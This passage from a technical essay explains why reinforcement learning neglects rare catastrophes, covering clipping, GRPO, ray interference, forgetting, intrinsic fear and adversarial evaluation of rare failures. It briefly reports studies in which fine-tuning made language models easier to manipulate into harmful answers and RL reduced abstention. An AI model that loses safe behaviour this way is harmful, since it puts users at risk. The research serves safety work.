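A tabular policy could cope with such a jump and might learn from one crash, since only its numbers for the bridge would change. In a neural network, the same update would also change behaviour elsewhere. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) warn in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that large updates can push a deep network's weights into regions where its error is high.

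A lower learning rate would avoid this, but it would make learning much slower. To bring the larger-stake update down to a size of 1, engineers would have to divide the learning rate by 100,000, and merging would then take 21.5 million updates to learn instead of 215. Ciosek and Whiteson point out that the best learning rate depends on the scale of the rewards, and that a task with significant rare events has more than one scale. They adjust the rate separately for each feature of the policy. More often, practitioners limit the size of the rewards or the updates, which also removes much of the stake.

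*Reward clipping* sets any reward beyond a fixed limit to that limit. DQN, a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari video games, clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work across games. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that eating a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can earn 1,600 points, which DQN counted as 1. When most rewards lie outside the limits, the agent maximises how often it is rewarded instead of how much. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that this makes learning easier where frequency is a good stand-in for the true goal, but can lead to worse policies where it isn't. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that the agent can no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

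With clipped rewards, the driving agent would lose 1 point for a crash at either stake. Without clipping, driving slower all winter is well worth losing 0.2 points per trip at the larger stake. With clipping, preventing the crashes is worth only 0.00001 points per trip, so the best policy is to drive at full speed despite the rare crashes. More data would not correct this, because clipping changes the goal.

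Van Hasselt and colleagues developed a gentler alternative called *Pop-Art*. It rescales the values that a network learns to predict, using their running mean and standard deviation, and adjusts the last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. The goal therefore survives, but the rescaled values have a limit. If each new value has a weight of $\beta$ in the running averages, no rescaled value can exceed

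$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}$$

in size, which is about 100 for $\beta=0.0001$. Applied to the returns of whole trips, this would turn the first crash into about −99.5 at the smaller stake and −100 at the larger. A penalty 10,000 times as large would make almost no difference to the first lesson. The larger crash would also raise the running standard deviation to about a million, so that a difference of 10 points between ordinary trips would shrink to 0.00001 until the running averages had forgotten the crash.

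*Gradient clipping* leaves the rewards alone and limits the length of the update. For a gradient $u$ and a threshold $c$, the clipped gradient is

$$\text{clip}_c(u)=\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)u$$

With an exact gradient, clipping only shortens some steps, but with sampled gradients it can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose one weight controls the agent's winter speed. Ordinary trips push it towards faster driving with a strength of 0.2, and a crash pushes it towards slower driving with a strength of $L$. At the larger stake, the average push is $0.2-1{,}000$, which strongly favours slowing down. If the gradient of each 1,000-trip batch is clipped at 1, about 99 batches in 100 push by 0.2 towards faster driving and the remaining one pushes by 1 towards slower driving, so the average push is about 0.19 towards faster driving. The clipping threshold would have to be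 above about 20 for the average to favour slowing down.

*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) proves that training with clipped, sampled gradients can fail to reach the optimum, no matter how small the steps are. Training may stop improving while the true gradient is still roughly as large as the smaller of $s$ and $s^2/c$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the sampled gradient and $c$ is the clipping threshold. *U-Clip* (2023) gives a small example of two problems with different solutions whose gradients become indistinguishable after clipping. Clipping is safer when the threshold is large enough compared with the noise, because the average clipped step then still points downhill, as *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves. But for the bridge at the larger stake, the noise in a batch is about 10,000,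 far above a threshold of 1.

*Advantage normalization* subtracts the batch's mean from each advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If one trip out of $N$ ends in a crash and the others are alike, the standard deviation is itself proportional to $L$. The normalized value of the crash is

$$-\sqrt{N-1}$$

whatever the penalty. For 1,000 trips that is about −31.6. In a batch without a crash, a value of 1 corresponds to 10 points, so the crash has the same weight as a loss of about 316 points would have there.

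The table gives the loss that a crash effectively stands for under each treatment, with batches of 1,000 trips.

| Treatment | Smaller stake | Larger stake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping the batch gradient at 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Normalizing advantages over the batch | about 316 | about 316 |

With exact gradients, the agent learned the bridge before merging only if the stake was above 50,000. All three treatments reduce the larger stake below that level, so the agent again learns the bridge after merging. A higher clipping threshold would preserve more of the stake, but it would also allow larger updates.

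### Small groups of sampled answers

Many developers train language models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which normalizes advantages over a much smaller set. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ answers, often 8 or 16. A checker or a reward model scores them, and each answer receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

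Suppose a coding assistant has a probability $p$ of 1 in 100,000 of answering a certain prompt with a command that deletes the user's files, and that all its other answers earn the same reward. The chance that a group of $G$ answers contains the failure is $1-(1-p)^G$, which is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes for rare successes. With groups of 8, the failure appears in about one group in 12,500. In all the others, the rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient.

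When the failure appears, its advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 100,000,000. Averaged over all groups, the push against the failure is therefore proportional to $p$ alone. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the expected signal from rare correct answers likewise shrinks in proportion to their probability.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses the case where each answer is simply right or wrong. It shows that the strength of a prompt's update equals the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so a group whose rewards are all equal, which the paper calls *silent*, produces no update. In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation would favour rare outcomes, because the average strength for an outcome with probability $p$ would approach $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead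 of $p(1-p)$. But for a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the average strength in a group of 8 is less than 1% of that large-group value.

Two popular variants of GRPO do not solve the problem. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a large penalty keeps its size and can cause an enormous update. DAPO discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward and samples new ones. This ensures that each update has a signal, but it does not make a failure more likely in any given answer.

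Nor does a group have to be silent to miss the failure. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update while missing a rare type of correct answer. The same formula works for a rare type of failure. If $m$ is the probability of any failure and $p$ the probability of the catastrophic kind, the chance is

$$(1-p)^G-(m-p)^G-(1-m)^G$$

If the assistant makes some ordinary mistake in 30% of its answers, about 94% of groups of 8 answers produce an update without containing the file-deleting command. The model keeps learning from its ordinary mistakes, but those updates don't directly discourage the catastrophic one.

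Groups of attempts often lack contrast even on mathematics problems, where failures are far more frequent. Bay and Yearick used a collection of 215,608 problems, each of which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had attempted 64 times. At the model's success rates, 44% of groups of 8 attempts and 17% of groups of 64 would lack contrast.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested how scarce failures affect learning, using 2,147 problems that a small reasoning model had failed between one and seven times in 128 attempts. At those rates, a group of 16 attempts has between a 12% and a 59% chance of including a failure. Ordinary training on these problems raised the model's average score on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training that started the model partway through its own failed answers, so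 that it failed about half the time, raised the score to 44.5%. The model could therefore still learn from these problems, but ordinary sampling rarely produced the failures it needed.

Adjusting the rewards is a weaker remedy than adding the missing examples. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compares several ways to restore the training signal on problems where every answer earns the same high reward. Adding constructed wrong answers to the group worked best, and changing only the reward statistics was less reliable. This agrees with the arithmetic, since a larger penalty cannot make up for a missing example.

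The evidence from safety training is less direct. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts and made progress only after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suggest that many groups contained only equally good answers, such as eight refusals of the same harmful request. They did not report how many groups had zero advantage, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

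Training can also suppress a failure that never appears in a group. Probabilities add up to one, so making other answers more likely makes the failure less likely, and discouraging similar answers may also discourage the failure. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, measured how far this goes in a very small test. They trained a language model to complete one prompt with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), so they could calculate the exact probability of an output containing a listed swear word. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. A method that trained a second model to find bad outputs, and then directly reduced their probability, lowered it much further with almost the same average reward.

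## How improvement removes the data an agent needs

Unlike the icy bridge, a danger that the agent causes becomes rarer as the agent improves. Suppose the driving agent starts out taking sharp bends too fast and skids off the road in 1 trip in 100. A batch of 1,000 trips then contains about ten skids, from which the agent quickly learns to slow down. Once it skids in only 1 trip in 100,000, 99% of batches contain no skids for it to learn from.

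The policy determines which states the agent visits, and those visits supply the data that shape the next policy, forming a feedback loop. Once the agent slows down for bends, it no longer sees the crashes it learned from, so nothing reinforces that lesson while the rest of the network keeps changing. It also stops practising how to steer out of a skid. If a patch of wet leaves makes it skid anyway, it has to rely on a skill it has hardly used.

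The loop can also keep an agent from learning a skill in the first place, because an agent that rarely does the right thing is rarely rewarded for it.

### Two skills that share a weight

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied the loop in a problem small enough to solve exactly. The agent faces one of two situations, equally often, and picks one of two actions. It earns a reward of 1 if the action matches the situation and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call a one-step problem like this a *contextual bandit*. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the agent's chances of choosing correctly in the two situations, training tries to raise $J_1+J_2$. The policy has three parameters:

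$$J_1=\sigma(\theta_1+\theta_3),\qquad J_2=\sigma(\theta_2-\theta_3),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first two parameters each affect only one situation. The third is a general preference for action 1 over action 2, so raising it helps in the first situation and hurts in the second.

The gradient for each skill is a fixed direction multiplied by $J(1-J)$, the same factor that slows an agent with a bad habit on the icy bridge. The $J$ appears because the agent has a success to reinforce only when it chooses correctly. In supervised learning, where every example contains the right answer, the factor is $1-J$. For an agent that chooses correctly 1 time in 1,000, the supervised factor is 1,000 times as large.

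Following the full gradient changes the first skill at the rate

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=2\big[J_1(1-J_1)\big]^2-J_1(1-J_1)\,J_2(1-J_2)$$

The first term is the progress the agent makes from practising situation 1. The second is the damage that practising situation 2 does through the shared parameter. The first skill gets worse whenever $J_2(1-J_2)$ is more than twice $J_1(1-J_1)$. For example, if the agent is right 10% of the time in situation 1 and 30% of the time in situation 2, then $J_2(1-J_2)$ is 0.21 and twice $J_1(1-J_1)$ is 0.18, so the first skill gets worse even though both situations come up equally often. Schaul and colleagues call this *winner-take-all* learning. They calculate that an agent whose skills are both near zero has about a 59% chance of starting in a winner-take-all region.

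Supervised learning has the same conflict over the shared parameter, but the first skill changes at the rate $J_1(1-J_1)(1-2J_1+J_2)$. At 10% and 30%, this rate is positive, so both skills improve.

In reinforcement learning, the weaker skill gets its turn once the agent has nearly mastered the stronger one, whose gradient then fades. By that time $J_1$ may be so low that the agent hardly ever earns the reward it needs to learn from. Total performance stalls on a plateau. The plateau is flattest near the point where $J_1+J_2=1$, and there total performance rises at the rate

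$$2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2$$

If the weaker skill is at 50% at that point, the rate is 0.125. If it has fallen to 1%, the rate is about 0.0002, more than 600 times slower. In simulations that began with $J_1+J_2=0.2$, about half the runs hit a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary.

Schaul and colleagues then removed the two conditions one at a time. They removed the interference by giving each situation its own parameters. They broke the link between the agent's performance and its data by using random actions or supervised training. Either change largely eliminated the plateaus. Even a policy that acts at random only 10% of the time keeps some learning signal when its skill is near zero.

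They also ran a version with eight situations and eight actions. The agent typically reached a total of about 3 out of 8 before its first plateau. After that, most learning curves looked like staircases, with the agent learning one skill at a time and each plateau lasting exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues offer two explanations. The agent gets worse at the last skills during every earlier stage, so when it starts to learn them, it performs far below its level at the start of training. Also, each update that improves the last skill may worsen the other seven, and correcting them then reverses the change to the shared parameters, so the agent keeps only the changes that don't affect the other skills.

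This is a model with very few parameters, and Schaul and colleagues stress that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning.

### When one skill counts for more

In the original model, both skills have equal weight. The following extension, which is not in the paper, gives them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, so that training raises $w_1J_1+w_2J_2$. The second skill then changes at the rate

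$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt}=J_2(1-J_2)\Big[2w_2J_2(1-J_2)-w_1J_1(1-J_1)\Big]$$

It gets worse whenever

$$w_1J_1(1-J_1)>2\,w_2J_2(1-J_2)$$

The natural weight for a driving skill is its expected loss share, which is 0.5 for merging and 0.1 for the icy bridge at the smaller stake. Suppose the two skills share a parameter in this way and the agent starts with a 50% success rate at each. The left-hand side is 0.125 and the right-hand side is 0.05, so the agent gets worse at crossing the bridge from the first update. Its success rate on the bridge falls to about 37% and begins to recover only when the agent merges correctly about 90% of the time. When the skills had separate parameters, the bridge skill improved slowly but didn't get worse.

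A bad habit makes the decline much worse. If the agent starts by braking gently on only 1 icy bridge in 1,000, icy bridges have almost no direct effect on what it learns, and every hundredfold increase in its odds of merging correctly cuts its odds of braking gently tenfold. By the time its merging errors have fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10,000, it brakes gently on only 1 icy bridge in 100,000.

At the larger stake, following the exact gradient instead makes the agent worse at merging while it learns to cross the bridge. But 99% of sampled batches contain no bridge. In those batches, $w_2$ is effectively zero, so learning to merge makes the agent worse at crossing the bridge, whatever the penalty for a crash.

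As the agent improves, it skids on bends less often. The weight training gives to skids depends partly on how often they happen, so training does less to preserve the agent's skill at handling them as that skill improves.

### Interference between problems in language models

Similar effects appear when developers train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 hard mathematics problems, with and without 256 easier ones it already solved about 30% of the time. The easier problems sped up progress on the hard ones at first, but the model ended up able to solve fewer hard problems than when it trained on them alone. Mixing in problems it solved about 60% of the time made the result even worse.

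They then reduced the experiment to one easy problem and one hard one. When the two were unrelated, the model quickly mastered the easy problem and stalled on the hard one. When they were closely related, the easy problem interfered less, but the model still needed many more training steps to learn the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference.

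Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured how training on one problem affects others. If the model trains on answer $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes the correct answer to the other less likely. Nguyen and colleagues tracked correct answers that the model had produced before training began. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability of those answers.

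Average accuracy did not show this loss. On a test called Minerva, training with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. The model solved many problems more reliably but stopped solving some that it had occasionally solved before. This pattern was common, but on one of the other three tests the same model improved on both measures.

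Clipping the policy updates did not prevent the interference, because the clipping limit applies only to answers in the current batch. Nguyen and colleagues found that changes to answers outside the batch exceeded the limit increasingly often as training continued.

### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

An agent can also lose a skill that it has fully learned. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with DQN, which estimates the future return of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. DQN trains on samples from a replay buffer, where experience from recent policies replaces older experience. Once the agent has avoided crashes for long enough, the buffer no longer contains any, however large the penalty for crashing. An unlimited buffer would only slow the forgetting, since crashes would make up an ever smaller share of the samples.

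Without new crashes, a table of values would keep its last estimate for a dangerous state. In a neural network, training on ordinary states also changes the estimates for dangerous ones, and there is no new crash data to correct the errors.

Their simplest example is a game called *Adventure Seeker*. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starting somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn it moves 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position, so the reward increases as it climbs. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. A good policy is simply to move right below a certain point and left above it. DQN quickly learned to avoid falling. With further training, it collapsed into always moving right, which leads over the edge, probably because in nearly all its recent experience, higher positions had earned more reward.

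In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DQN's rate of catastrophes leveled off above zero.

A simple calculation shows why the rate might settle above zero. Suppose the driving agent takes a bend too fast with probability $q$ per trip and loses $L$ each time, while ordinary trips push the same parameter towards higher speed with constant strength $\delta$. The two forces balance when

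$$L\,q(1-q)=\delta,\qquad\text{so}\quad q\approx\frac{\delta}{L}\ \text{ when }\delta\text{ is much smaller than }L$$

With $L=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, the agent crashes once in 100,000 trips, indefinitely. A larger penalty makes crashes rarer, but the agent still needs an occasional crash to counter the push. If the developers clip the penalty to 1, the crash rate settles at about 11% of trips.

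This balance is the best trade-off for the average return if the push towards speed comes from real benefits of driving faster. If the push comes from unrelated skills that share the parameter, the agent keeps crashing for no benefit. With sampled data, nothing opposes the push between crashes, so at a learning rate of 1, the probability of a crash rises about tenfold every 23 updates until one occurs.

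### A separate model of danger

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, stores information about danger separately from the policy. They train a second network, the fear model $F$, to predict the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the *fear radius*. After each catastrophe, the algorithm adds the last few states before it to a permanent danger buffer and the earlier ones to a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each buffer, so danger examples make up half its training data however rare new ones become. The algorithm can keep all the danger examples because there are few catastrophes.

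The prediction then lowers the value that DQN learns for each action:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ is DQN's estimate of future return, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent therefore receives a penalty whenever it approaches danger, even if the replay buffer no longer contains any crashes.

An extra penalty could make the agent too cautious, so Lipton and colleagues bound the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger zone at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. The best policy under the modified reward then gives up at most

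$$\lambda\,\varepsilon$$

of average reward per step. The proof is short. The original best policy would pay at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in fear penalties, so the best policy under the modified reward must do at least that well, and removing its penalties can only raise its score. In *Adventure Seeker*, where $\lambda$ was 40, a best policy that spent 0.1% of its time in danger zones would give a maximum loss of 0.04. If it spent more than 2.5% of its time there, the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

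This bound assumes a perfect fear model. A second theorem shows that the loss from the model's errors shrinks as the model trains on more data, but the proof assumes that the states the agent visits stay fixed. An appendix adds a term for how those states change from one policy to the next, so the feedback loop can weaken this guarantee too.

In *Adventure Seeker*, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. Agents with fear models also did far better than plain DQN at Cart-Pole. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others failed repeatedly because their fear models reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 gave earlier warnings.

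Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the fear model brought higher scores and fewer lost lives. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, plain DQN scored nothing over a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross. In *Seaquest*, an underwater shooting game, the fear model raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as it did without the model. The researchers suggest that the agent may have accepted more deaths in exchange for points.

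They also tried showing DQN its stored catastrophes more often, without a fear model, and found no improvement on the toy problems. This suggests that the warning zone matters, and not only the memory of the crash itself. The agent still has to experience catastrophes before the fear model can predict them. Agents lose many lives in Atari games, so these experiments don't show how well a fear model would learn from one or two crashes.

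### Losing safe behaviour during continued training

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep to a safety rule when their task changes. The study trained a simulated robot arm to turn off a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, and then repeated the sequence. A coffee mug stood in the way throughout, and the arm incurred a cost for tipping it. One of the algorithms was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep a policy's average cost below a limit.

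CPO's costs jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same. This first jump is weak evidence of forgetting, because a new movement could tip the mug even if the agent remembered the rule. The costs jumped again when the button task returned later, which is harder to explain by the movement being new. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot to respect the rule when the reward changed.

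The paper's own method, Safe EWC, avoided these jumps. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks and subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. But it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, and an arm that completes few tasks has fewer chances to tip a mug. On a simpler running robot with a speed limit, Safe EWC had the lowest safety costs of the eight algorithms tested and still earned slightly more reward than CPO.

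The evidence from reinforcement learning on language models is mixed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reviews earlier findings that reinforcement learning can sharply reduce refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems, and that reasoning models are often worse at abstaining even as their accuracy improves. Rewarding only correct answers would encourage this, because a model can sometimes earn the reward by guessing but never by refusing.

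Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found no such loss for harmful requests. After reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, models' share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. In models that had learned reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, it rose by about 25 points.

Their theoretical explanation is that the more often a whole way of answering succeeds, the more this kind of training favours it. If success is unrelated to safety, the model's average safety stays the same. Success is plausibly unrelated to safety in arithmetic, but not for a driving agent whose reward favours speed.

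The average also doesn't show some losses. One 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of 1,000 harmful prompts before training on mathematics and 15.7% afterwards. A mathematics model that started out much less safe improved from 62.6% to 52.6% on the same prompts. These failures are common enough to count in an ordinary test, so the study can't show what happens to failures that occur once in 100,000 answers.

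Supervised fine-tuning provides clearer evidence of forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two language models became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmless data, including mathematics problems and code. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to stock refusals. A model learned to give a fixed refusal within about 100 training steps, as quickly as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a response has little connection to the model's other knowledge, so later training easily overwrites it.

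They replaced the stock refusals with answers that explained why each request was harmful. In one model, this produced the lowest rate of harmful answers of the nine kinds of safety training they compared, both before and after further fine-tuning. But the rate still rose from 10.5% before the fine-tuning to 70.1% after it.

### Never learned, learned late or forgotten

A policy that crashes on the icy bridge may never have learned to cross it, may still be learning, or may have learned and then forgotten. The developers can't find out which by testing only the final policy. They need *checkpoints*, copies of the policy saved at different points during training. They also need to place each copy on icy bridges deliberately, since ordinary trips would almost never include one. The table shows crash rates that such tests might find if the developers deployed the policy after 5,000 updates.

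| History | After 100 updates | After 1,000 | After 5,000 (deployed) | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Learned late | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Learned, then forgotten | 60% | 2% | 99% | Rises and falls |

Developers need older checkpoints to tell whether an agent forgot a skill or never learned it. If the checkpoints are widely spaced, they can still miss a skill that the agent learned and forgot between two of them.

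Telling the first two histories apart requires more training, and no finite amount can prove that the agent would never have learned. A record of how many icy bridges appeared in training narrows the possible causes. If there were none, the agent lacked data. If there were hundreds and the crash rate never moved, the developers could train a fresh network of the same size on recorded bridge crossings alone. If that network learned the skill, the original was not too small, which would suggest that other skills interfered. This test is in line with Schaul and colleagues' suggestion to train a separate network for each component on the same fixed data. The developers could also check whether the reward makes preventing crashes worthwhile.

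A low crash rate per trip might mean only that the agent rarely speeds, so two tests are needed for skids on bends. One should start the agent well before the bend to see whether it slows down, and the other should start it in a skid to see whether it can recover. The skid test matters because an agent may have learned to avoid skids without learning to control one, or may have lost its ability to recover after it stopped skidding.

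How to fix an agent that fails on icy bridges depends on its training history. If it is only learning slowly, more training helps. If it has never met an icy bridge, it needs examples, and if it has forgotten how to handle one, it needs a way to keep examples in its training data. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would restore the forgotten skill, but the agent would lose whatever else it had learned since, and it could lose the skill again unless the training changed.

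## What learning curves and average returns hide

Developers usually monitor training with a learning curve, which plots average return against the amount of training. They tend to stop when the curve levels off, and many keep the checkpoint with the highest average return. But an agent can gain or lose a skill it rarely needs without visibly changing the curve.

### An ordinary part and a rare part

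Expected return is a weighted sum of two averages:

$$J=(1-p)\,J_{\text{ordinary}}+p\,J_{\text{rare}}$$

Here $J_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average return over episodes without the rare case, $J_{\text{rare}}$ is the average return over episodes with it, and $p$ is the fraction of episodes that include it. On the icy bridge at the smaller stake, $J_{\text{rare}}$ ranges from −9,900 if the agent always crashes to 100 if it never does. Since $p$ is 0.00001, going from always crashing to never crashing raises $J$ by only 0.1.

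If a developer knows $J$ only to within $e$, estimating $J_{\text{rare}}$ from it gives an uncertainty of $e/p$. An error of 0.1 in the average becomes an error of 10,000 in the return on the bridge, which is the whole range. A curve that has settled at about 100 is therefore compatible with any level of skill at crossing the bridge. If ordinary driving improves by 0.2 points per trip while the agent completely loses its ability to cross the bridge, the average still rises by 0.1.

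At the larger stake, the exact average ranges from −900 to 100, so it would reveal the problem. But developers can only estimate it from a sample of trips.

### What 10,000 test trips reveal

Suppose the agent crashes on every icy bridge, and the developers test it on 10,000 trips. The chance that the test includes no icy bridge is $0.99999^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. In that case, the average return is about 100 at either stake. Ordinary returns have a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error of the average is $10/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$. At the smaller stake, the crashes lower the expected return by 0.1, the same as the standard error, so the drop would be hard to notice even for someone who knew the exact average return of ordinary trips.

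The standard error is also misleading, because the developers calculate it from the same trips, none of which included the bridge. With crashes included, the variance of a single trip's return is about $\sigma^2+pL^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation without crashes and $L$ is the stake.

| | Smaller stake | Larger stake |
|---|---|---|
| True average return | 99.9 | −900 |
| Result of a test with no icy bridge (90% of tests) | about 100 | about 100 |
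| Result of a test with one crash (9% of tests) | about 99 | about −9,900 |
| Standard error calculated from a test with no icy bridge | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Actual standard error | 0.33 | about 3,160 |

At the larger stake, no test of this size gives a result near the true average of −900. Nine in ten results are far too high, and the rest are far too low.

A learning curve built from 100 such tests would be flat with about ten downward spikes. Smoothing the curve or plotting medians would erase most of this evidence. A long stretch without spikes is some evidence that the agent has learned the rare case, because an agent that always crashed in that case would have only a 0.7% chance of getting through 50 consecutive tests without a spike. But that evidence is about 50 checkpoints together, and the developers will deploy only one.

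Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show how badly the usual statistical guarantee fares here. If losses lie between 0 and $a$, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that the true average loss exceeds the measured one by at most $\epsilon$, provided the number of test episodes is at least

$$n\ge\frac{a^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

In their example, a single crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The range $a$ is then about $10^8$ times as large as it would be without crashes, so the same guarantee requires $10^{16}$ times as many trips.

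### Using weaker agents to find a strong agent's failures

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drives a car around a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counts as a catastrophic failure. In the second, an agent controls a humanoid body that starts in a random standing pose, and it fails if it falls. The agents are small by today's standards, but they took little enough compute to run for millions of episodes, so the researchers could measure their failure rates directly.

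The researchers had already tried to make the agents reliable. Training the drivers on tracks with sharper bends cut their failure rate about 20-fold, and giving the humanoids examples of successful standing cut theirs about fourfold. The median driving agent still crashed once in 1,000 episodes. The median humanoid, after almost 300,000 training episodes, fell once in 110,000 episodes. If it were tested on another 300,000 random episodes, there would be a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

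To find failures faster, the researchers trained a second network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from given starting conditions. The final humanoid fell too rarely to supply enough examples, but earlier versions had fallen much more often, and the training logs had recorded those failures. For each logged episode, the network received the starting pose, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent had added to its actions to explore, and it learned to predict whether the episode had ended in a fall. The researchers left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed constantly.

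For the humanoid, the search algorithm drew 10,000 random poses, chose the one with the highest predicted risk and ran the agent from it. It repeated this with new poses until the agent fell. For the car, it drew 1,000 tracks at a time. The table gives results for the median agent.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes per failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
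| Median reduction | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, guided search, including training the predictor | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |

They also tried rerunning the starting poses that had caused falls during training, most recent first, which needs no predictor. For the median humanoid, this found a fall after about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those poses and still fell from others, so passing a test built from old failures did not show that the agent was safe.

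### From finding failures to measuring their frequency

Guided search finds failures, but it can't tell how often they would occur in normal use, because it deliberately picks difficult starts. To estimate the frequency, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew each start $x$ with a probability

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is its natural probability and $f(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure from it, and they weighted each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$.

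The square root appears because the same start can end well or badly, depending on chance events the tester doesn't control. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of $p(x)^2f(x)/q(x)$ over all starts, and this sum is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $p\sqrt f$. Sampling in proportion to $pf$ instead would run too many episodes from starts that nearly always lead to failure and too few from those that only sometimes do.

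For example, suppose a predictor gives the driving agent an 81% chance of crashing on an icy bridge and a one-in-a-million chance on any other trip. Sampling trips in proportion to the square roots of these probabilities, 0.9 and 0.001, would put an icy bridge in about 1 test trip in 112 instead of 1 in 100,000, and each crash there would count as about 0.0011 of a crash. If the agent always crashes on icy bridges, the estimated crash rate averages 1 in 100,000. The weights make this estimate correct even though the predictor's 81% was wrong.

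In the driving task, 750 episodes were enough to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 under random testing. In the humanoid task, 15,000 were enough, compared with 510,000.

### When weaker agents fail in different ways

The method assumes that earlier agents fail more often than the final one but in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case where the chance of failure is a product:

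$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

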